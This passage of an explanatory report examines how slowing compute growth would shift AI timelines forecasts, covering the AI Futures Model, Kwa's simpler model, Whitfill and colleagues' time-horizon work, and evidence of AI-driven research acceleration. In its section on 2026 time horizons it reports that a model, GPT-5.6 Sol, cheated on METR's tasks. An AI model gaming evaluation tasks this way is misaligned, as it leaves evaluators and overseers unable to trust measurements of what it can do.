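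Even before then, training compute grows more slowly than the company's total. In Dean's forecast, training runs take 40% of the company's compute until 2026 but only 20% by late 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 6% to 35%. Between 2026 and the last quarter of 2027, compute for training less than doubles, while compute for experiments grows about 22-fold. Dean reasons that experiments become the bottleneck once AI supplies plenty of research labour. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

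### The first slowdown assumption

The forecast of when AI would take over coding came from a separate model, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as the company has engineers. The more detailed of its methods first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback.

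They count these months at the 2024 pace of progress, half of which comes from compute and half from software. From 2029, they halve the rate of compute scaling, because they doubt that companies can keep raising training budgets so quickly without having built a superhuman coder. Growth of 4x a year, for example, would become 2x. Software progress doesn't slow, so total progress falls to 75% of the 2024 pace, and a gap that would take 24 months at that pace takes 32.

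Lifland and Jurkovic also expect the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028, and they halve the human-driven part of software progress. The effect on the overall pace depends on what AI is contributing by then. Suppose AI has tripled the pace of software research. Halving the human part lowers the pace from 3 to 1.5 if AI multiplies what people do, but only to 2.5 if AI's contribution is added to theirs. Lifland and Jurkovic take the geometric mean of the two results, which is about 1.9 in this example.

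In May 2025 Lifland revised both the compute and labour schedules. The new compute schedule did not change the median of the simpler method, which extrapolates the time horizon, but delayed the median of the detailed method by two months. The new labour schedule also left the simpler method's median unchanged and delayed the detailed method's by four months. These changes are small because the April medians, August 2027 and December 2028, fall before the compute slowdown starts. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which affects every year, delayed the medians by 13 and 8 months respectively.

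### How compute enters the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced these methods with a single model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a slightly different first milestone, the automated coder, which can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which also makes the company's human researchers obsolete. The last is superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

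The model starts from a projection of the leading company's compute over time. Fixed percentages of that compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how capable the AI is. In the original version, the effective compute needed for an automated coder comes from extrapolating METR's time horizon.

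The model calculates software progress from experiment compute and the coding labour supplied by humans and AIs. It combines these inputs in a CES function, the same kind of formula that Davidson and GATE use for tasks. Its ρ is about −0.15, so a shortage of chips holds research back even when labour is abundant, though less severely than in Davidson's model. Both inputs have diminishing returns. The model raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65, so doubling it counts as an increase of only 1.57x. The CES function's output is then multiplied by the quality of researchers' judgement about which experiments to run ("research taste") to give the research effort in the growth equation for software.

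Slower compute growth reduces effective compute in two ways. It shrinks training runs, and it slows software progress because the company can run fewer experiments and fewer AI coders. The compute series is exogenous, so AI in the model never speeds up chip design or production, and higher AI revenue never increases chip purchases beyond the schedule.

The forecasters expect growth to slow as companies run up against limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the version of the old model that extrapolates the time horizon. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the difference of five years as follows:

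| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI that is not yet a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to software research | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly the time horizon trend | 1 year |

The slower schedules account for about a fifth of the shift, and the breakdown does not separate the effect of compute from that of labour. The third row also concerns compute, but it reflects a change in the equations rather than in the schedules. In the old model, software research needed only labour, so a shortage of chips could not slow it.

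### Thomas Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's approximation shows what the compute series looks like after 2030. Kwa works at METR and had written a summary of the AI Futures Model, which he found very complex. It has 33 parameters, and a single one of them, for how the time horizon trend bends, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published a version with eight parameters and no time horizon, as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

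dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human research labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation is the growth equation for software with the research effort written out. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets L / (1 − f) labour. This corresponds to the minimum gain from automation in Davidson's model.

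In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly further progress turns into automation. These are Kwa's inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5–4.2 |
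| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12–35% |
| Difficulty of further software progress (β) | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour (L) | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute (C) | grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, falling in a straight line to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa calls the ranges "basically educated guesses" and draws from them independently. Using the middle of each range, going from 37.5% to 99% of tasks takes 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. In January 2026, effective compute grows by 5 × 2.6 = 13x a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. If that pace continued, AI would reach 99% in late 2031.

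His median is somewhat later, which he gives as both mid-2032 and late 2032. Automation speeds up research, but diminishing returns and the slower schedules slow it down by slightly more. Automation also helps less than one might expect. With mid-range exponents, going from 50% to 99% of tasks automated raises research output only about 2.3-fold, compared with 1.9-fold from a single year of 2.6x compute growth. Human and AI coders each have much less compute to work with than today in the simulations that reach 99% around 2030, but about as much as today in those that reach it around 2035.

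Several of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious: AI never automates the last few tasks, doing more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, and capability does not speed up unless its inputs do. But the model also combines labour and compute by simple multiplication, which is optimistic because unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa does not include research taste as a separate skill, so he does not use the model to forecast what happens after AI can do the research. He spent about 15 hours on the work and could not usefully test it on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

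Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls. His example of a stall combines slower compute and labour growth around 2030 with a lack of new architectures and of new ways to spend resources on better performance. Growth also slows around 2030 in his own schedules, but most of his simulations still pass 99% automation of AI R&D in the early to middle 2030s.

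### The schedule after 2030

According to METR's note, the compute schedule agrees with Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and approximates the AI Futures series after 2030. Growth drops abruptly and then declines gradually over a long period. The drop from 2.6x to 2x removes about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, half as much as the slowdown Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in 2025. Human labour slows far more sharply, from doubling every year to growing 10% a year, which removes 86% of its logarithmic growth. Compute still counts for more in Kwa's version because labour has at most about a third of the combined weight.

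The table compares the taper with constant growth at the earlier rate of 2.6x and at the 1.55x rate that Nesov and Dean agreed on. All three start from the same level at the beginning of 2030.

| Year | Growth factor in Kwa's schedule | Compute in Kwa's schedule | At a constant 2.6x | At a constant 1.55x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.00x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2035 | 1.87x | 28 | 119 | 9 |
| 2040 | 1.73x | 545 | 14,000 | 80 |
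| 2045 | 1.60x | 7,300 | 1.7 million | 720 |
| 2050 | 1.46x | 64,000 | 200 million | 6,400 |

By 2035, the taper leaves computing power at a quarter of what uninterrupted growth would have produced. But growth is still much faster than the Nesov–Dean estimate, and doesn't slow to that estimate's 1.55x a year until about 2047. A further 2,000-fold increase takes a little over 12 years under the taper, compared with 17 at the Nesov–Dean rate.

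That schedule is fairly optimistic for a world where AI has not yet transformed the economy. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the 545-fold increase between 2030 and 2040 requires about 19 times as much money invested in chips. Nesov thought one training system could cost at most $140 billion without a commercial breakthrough. A company with that much invested in chips in 2030 would need about $2.6 trillion invested in 2040.

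The comparison is inexact because Nesov's figure covers only training compute, while Kwa's C also includes compute for experiments. A leading company's compute could also grow faster than the world's for a few more years if the company took a larger share of the chips, but probably not through the 2040s.

Before 2030, the schedule looks too slow, if anything. Its growth rate of 2.6x a year is barely higher than that of worldwide sales of AI computing power, and the leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's. A single schedule may therefore be too slow for the late 2020s and too fast for the 2030s, and the two errors would partly cancel in a forecast for 2035.

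### Forecasts during 2026

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, checked AI 2027 against the first nine months of data. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. They thought no company had trained a model substantially bigger than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

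If progress continued at 65%, the scenario's takeoff (from full coding automation to superintelligence) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the AI Futures Model to account for expected slowdowns in the growth of training compute and staff, which delayed the start by roughly half a year, to mid-2028, and the end by about a year, to mid-2030. The effect is noticeable for such early dates, and it fits the usual pattern, in which later milestones move more.

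The forecasts then moved earlier for reasons that had little to do with compute. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2x, a gain of 1x over working without AI, and thought this gain was doubling every five months. He expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20x, or a gain of 19x. Reaching that gain would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

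This short calculation leaves out compute. The full model includes it because data-centre growth could slow before the milestone, but the growth schedule changes little over 21 months.

Before the August update, some of the forecasters had allowed for government intervention and others had not. Since then, all of their dates have been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition excludes a pause or a legal limit on training. The forecasts still include the ordinary slowdown in compute growth, because the compute series reflects limits on chips, energy and investment.

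In the AI Futures Project's August post, Brendan Halstead describes the inputs in that series as "somewhat rough" and notes that nobody had updated them since December 2025, although he had become more optimistic about capital spending on AI. The steep rise in analysts' spending forecasts during 2026 supports his optimism. An updated series would probably grow faster up to 2028. It is less clear whether it would also grow faster in the 2030s, because companies that spend more now reach the limits of their cash flow and the chip supply sooner.

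The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

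They kept the existing model and selected the simulations that matched the new estimate. Half of those reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026 makes the date later, because simulations that meet this condition tend to accelerate less. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, uplift and the share of automated tasks give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

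In the update, Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team also says that its model failed to predict the acceleration and that it does not yet know why, so selecting the model's fastest simulations may not be a reliable fix.

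| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Lifland, two methods | Superhuman coder | August 2027 and December 2028 |
| May 2025, Lifland, two methods | Superhuman coder | February 2029 and March 2030 |
| December 2025, model with Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | late 2030 |
| December 2025, Lifland's own view | Automated coder | mid-2032 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo's own view | Automated coder | 2030 |
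| February 2026, Kwa | 99% of AI research tasks automated | mid- or late 2032 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| November 2026, all of the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### What the later schedule still affects

Suppose two forecasters use the same model and the same compute series until the end of 2029, but one assumes growth continues at 2.6x after that and the other assumes it stops. Both get the same date from every simulation that reaches the milestone before 2030. If more than half of the simulations do so, their medians are also identical.

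The AI Futures Model was in this position by August. With Halstead's inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The growth schedule after 2030 can therefore change the automated coder's arrival date in only 30% of the simulations. These probabilities seemed too high to Halstead, so his own estimates were 60% and 80%.

The slowdown matters a good deal in simulations with unlucky inputs, such as a high compute requirement or software that improves slowly, because they have to make their remaining progress while compute and staff grow more slowly each year. In December 2025 the model's 90th percentile with Lifland's inputs was 2062, more than thirty years after its median. By 2062, compute growth in Kwa's schedule has stopped slowing and stays at 1.25x. When asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast, one of the forecasters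 replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog that bad news could widen it, partly because compute and labour grow more slowly in the model's later years.

The schedule also affects the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, which can extend into the 2030s even if the automated coder arrives before 2030. With Lifland's inputs, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. In the other 57% of simulations, compute grows for three years or more between the two milestones. If the automated coder arrives at the end of 2030, compute grows by a factor of 7.4 over the next three years in Kwa's schedule, compared with 17.6 at the old rate.

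How much the company needs that compute depends on research taste, meaning the AI's judgement about experiments. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if nothing else improved. Growing compute then sustains progress that might otherwise stall. This is also why the new model produces fewer extremely slow takeoffs than the model behind AI 2027, which held compute constant after the superhuman coder arrived.

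If the November forecast is right, most of the milestones will have passed before growth slows in any of these schedules. Growth in the later years would matter again if METR's estimate of the current speed-up turns out too high, or if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, as Lifland and colleagues urge. A delay of several years would move the milestones into the 2030s, when the schedule affects the median.

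## How slower compute growth carries over into software progress

Effective compute grows through both added computing power and better software, so every model needs an assumption about what happens to software progress once compute growth slows. Software efficiency may stay on its trend because researchers keep having good ideas, or its growth may slow too because researchers need chips to test those ideas.

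Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months while training compute grows 3.9x a year and software efficiency 3.5x, roughly the rates of 2019–2025. The table shows how many months a doubling takes after compute slows, if the horizon depends on effective compute as described below.

| Growth of training compute per year | Software stays on trend | Software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
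| 3.9x | 7 | 7 |
| 2x | 9 | 14 |
| 1.4x | 12 | 28 |
| none | 15 | no further doublings |

At 1.4x a year, the rate Nesov assumed after 2028, the treatment of software matters more than the slowdown's direct effect on training runs.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the proportional case from two equations:

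Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, C is training compute, A is software efficiency and E is the compute a company uses for research experiments. F can be any smooth function, so the only assumption about the horizon is that it depends on effective compute. The software equation is the usual one from growth economics, with experiment compute as the only research input.

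The result follows in four steps:

1. In logarithms, the horizon grows at γ × (growth of C + growth of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same.
2. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.
3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the company's R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total. The horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of R&D compute.
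4. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been constant. A constant γ makes F a power law, in which every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Going from 4x a year to 2x a year is a halving on a logarithmic scale.

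Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. With these values, ten times as much R&D compute multiplies the horizon by 7.7. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and better software from more experiments contributes a factor of 2.7.

The most important assumption is that research labour does not limit software progress. In these equations, neither hiring more people nor automating their work makes software improve faster. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. They consider their model accurate only if compute is the main bottleneck, or only until such a feedback loop begins.

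Constant shares are a milder assumption, but companies could change the shares in a slowdown. Denain and Wu, who studied the stock-market filings of the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai for Epoch AI, point out that the final training run comes after a long period of exploration. Companies run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Suppose the final run takes a tenth of R&D compute and a company raises this to a fifth. Training compute doubles, while experiment compute falls by 11%. With λ/β at 0.95, effective compute ends up about 1.8 times as high and the horizon 1.3 times as long, with no additional chips. The company can repeat this only a few times before too little experiment compute is left to reallocate.

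### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Under the power law, if methods stay the same and only training compute changes, a plot of the horizon against compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope should also be the same for families of models trained with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues could check these predictions.

They used two model families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For Llama, they measured the horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred it from other benchmarks. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, giving each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. This shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not explain (a partial R² of 0.906).

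The lines flatten somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, which relates model size and data to training error. They replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error, and the R² rose to 0.949.

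A good linear fit over four orders of magnitude is useful evidence, but it comes from only two families, and a slightly curved relationship would also produce a high R². The paper does not treat the fit as decisive either. More importantly, the test covers only the link from effective compute to the horizon. It deliberately holds software constant, so it cannot show whether software progress depends on experiments, which is the more disputed half of the model.

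The same slope gives an estimate of past software progress, because any growth in the horizon that compute does not explain must come from software. The estimate is 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x, and it includes improvements made after the main training run, which many earlier estimates leave out. If software had grown 37x a year, compute would have contributed much less of the past growth than the central estimate suggests.

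### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending projections

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows as quickly as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, R&D compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

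| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50%, if returns to compute decline | 7 years |

For a given task length, slower compute growth delays the 80% reliability milestone more than the 50% milestone. AI reaches the 50% milestone earlier, so more of the progress towards it takes place while compute is still growing quickly.

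The last row comes from a robustness check in which Whitfill and colleagues refitted the data from two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, with a curve in which γ falls as training compute rises. This curve fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but it lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The delay grows because each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so more of the progress is still to come when compute growth slows. If returns to compute are instead increasing, the delays in the main forecast are too long.

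Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. Its assumption about chip prices may understate the delays, because price-performance may also improve more slowly when spending on chips slows, as Todd argued in his reply to Nesov.

### Research labour in place of experiments

Adding human researchers to the software equation changes the forecast only slightly. In this variant, Whitfill and colleagues multiply labour and experiment compute together, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its previous rate of 1.6x a year while the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still affects the horizon directly, and staff growth this slow contributed little to begin with. Hiring may slow along with compute, because both depend on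 the same investment, in which case the growth rate of the horizon again falls by 50%.

But AI systems can add research labour much faster than a company can hire. With the same inputs, labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to offset compute growth slowing from 4x to 2x a year. AI might sustain that rate for at least a few years, which hiring could not do.

Whether extra labour helps that much depends on how easily it can replace experiments. A researcher with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose the promising ones and run them at a smaller scale, but confirming an idea eventually requires a large experiment. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the parameter in Davidson's task function. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it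 is below 1, compute caps research effort however much labour there is.

The table shows how much more research labour would keep software progress on its trend in 2035 if experiment compute fell short of its own trend. Experiment compute would be at about a quarter of its trend level under Kwa's compute taper and about a thirteenth at the Nesov–Dean rate. The calculation weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, as in a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and varies only σ.

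| Elasticity of substitution | Compute at a quarter of trend | Compute at a thirteenth of trend |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (simple multiplication) | 3.1x labour | 8x labour |
| σ = 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 4x labour | 25x labour |
| σ = 0.67 (Davidson's value for tasks) | 30x labour | impossible |

Values of σ = 1 and σ = 0.87 lead to similar conclusions for a mild slowdown, but in a severe one, whether AI labour can keep software progress on trend depends on small differences in σ.

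The best-known attempt to estimate σ produced two contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. If raw compute is the relevant input, this response implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily.

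In their other version, researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models. Because frontier models keep growing, each such experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher's salary, even though computation has become cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

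Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they warn, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. In their concave variant, Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute.

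In the version with near-frontier experiments, the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. If the two slow together, that number stays the same, so slower compute growth does not hold back software progress. Labour could not speed up software progress either. The proportional result therefore requires both a shortage of experiments and software progress that depends on the absolute amount of experiment compute. This means that experiments of a fixed size must still be informative when frontier models are larger.

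AI labour also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A company that replaces experiments with AI labour needs chips to run that labour, though better software lets the same chips run more copies.

Companies with few chips provide only imperfect evidence of how slower compute growth would affect software progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. But smaller companies can also learn from the leaders' published ideas and train on the output of their models, so even if a smaller company keeps up, its progress may depend on experiments that other companies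 paid for.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The newest evidence comes from a company whose research labour has probably grown much faster than its compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had doubled, mostly due to AI. That estimate led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around it as 1.3x to 3x. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

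In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that the speed-up in labour must be much larger than 2x if the estimate is right. Software is only one part of effective compute, so it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour is now around 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

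In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that a smaller increase in labour would be enough, with overall progress doubling when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure for software progress alone, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Either doubling, being driven by labour, contradicts the simplest version of the Whitfill model, in which labour makes no difference. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) likewise thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but he still considers it plausible that a bottleneck will appear later.

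The strength of this evidence depends on whether Anthropic's R&D compute accelerated too. Davidson writes that it did not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, since their ideas are worth little until they are tested. Accounting for such an increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays on its old path, but only twice as much if compute doubles too.

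Larger training runs may also have contributed to Anthropic's rapid progress. Todd noted in an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the company's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. An unusually large jump in training compute would bring progress forward, but the company could not repeat such a jump every year.

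Even if AI labour caused the whole acceleration, this happened while chips were plentiful and their number was growing quickly. In a slowdown, companies would have a lot of labour but slow-growing compute, and no company has yet been in that position. The doubling at Anthropic makes it unlikely that software progress would at first slow fully in proportion to compute. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen after ten years of compute growth at 1.4x.

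### Better methods that need larger training runs

Compute affects software progress through the size of training runs as well as through experiments. Some methods, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. These methods stop adding to software progress as soon as runs stop growing, even if researchers can run all the experiments they want.

Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how large the effect might be in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and another with 3 × 10^25 in the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so software appears to have improved 3.3x. But if the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25. Without growth in scale, the gain is therefore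 2.5x, about a quarter smaller in logarithmic terms.

Davidson expects the real effect to be small because he thinks companies compare their methods every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. Estimates that span a decade could include a much larger effect, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggested. The similar slopes of the Llama and Qwen families are weak evidence against a large effect, since better methods that depend on scale should produce a steeper line. But both families use the Transformer, so comparing them would miss a change as large as the switch from the LSTM.

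### The lag between compute and software

When compute growth slows, software progress takes time to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because they calculate that software completes half of its adjustment within months when compute grows quickly. They expect the transition to take slightly longer in a slowdown.

Under the software equation, if growth in experiment compute drops abruptly from 3.9x a year to 1.4x, software growth falls gradually from 3.5x a year to about 1.4x. Half of the fall happens within 8 months if λ is 1 and within 16 months if λ is 0.5, but nine-tenths of it takes between three and a half and seven years.

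A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a longer delay, with progress not obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032 if compute scaling slows greatly by 2029. Companies need time to learn how to use much larger training systems, find enough data for them and avoid failed training runs. Experiments on an unchanged number of chips also reach diminishing returns only gradually.

The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies added no more compute or staff, the rate of software progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to make better use of the people and chips they already had.

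This guess can be checked against the software equation. With constant research inputs, the growth rate of software halves after 1/(β × g) years, where g is the initial logarithmic growth rate. If software improves 3.5x a year, g is 1.25, and halving takes between ten months (at β = 1) and 2.7 years (at β = 0.3) over the range of β that Kwa uses. The commenter's guess fits the lower values of β, at which ideas become harder to find more slowly. If software is now improving 10x a year, as Ho estimates, halving takes only 5 to 17 months, because researchers use up the available ideas faster.

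A lag of two or three years would affect the nearest milestones most. If the past trend continues, AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, only about a year after compute slows in OpenAI's projections. If all AI progress lags by as much as the commenter expects, this milestone should arrive with little delay. If only software lags, the milestone would still be somewhat delayed, because smaller training runs reduce effective compute as soon as companies train the next models.

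### Time horizons measured in 2026

Measurements from 2026 can show whether the old compute trend was a good starting point and whether the horizon still grows in step with compute. They cannot show whether the forecast slowdown is right, because that forecast also keeps compute on its old trend until about 2028.

The seven-month doubling trend has turned out too slow. On that trend, a horizon that reaches one working month (167 hours) during 2029 would pass 12 hours between October 2026 and October 2027. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in early March that METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even its lower end is roughly on or ahead of the trend.

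The time horizon also seems to have grown faster than compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's horizon and R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown 6.9x a year. If the two were still growing at nearly the same rate, R&D compute would have grown about 7x a year. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3x a year and price-performance has improved 1.49x a year, which implies that its compute has grown only about 4.5x a year. The comparison is rough because the spending includes compute for customers and the horizon trend covers several companies.

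*METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies initially used very little of it and could increase it quickly. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If this explanation is right, the proportional relationship could return after a one-time gain. If AI research labour is the cause instead, the relationship has broken down for the reason Whitfill and colleagues identified.

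Later measurements are too uncertain to settle the question. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. The model's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At the historical pace, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals 32 months of progress.

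Growth rates, which the Whitfill model uses, are more reliable than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The starting level matters much more in a forecast with a slowdown, because a shift of that size moves a milestone by about eight months when the horizon doubles every seven months, but by almost three years when it doubles every 28 months.

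The power law may overstate how quickly time horizons grow with compute, because equal multiples of human working time may not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The power law may still hold for the long tasks in the forecasts, but a slope fitted partly to the easier range would be too steep for them, and the real delays would be longer.

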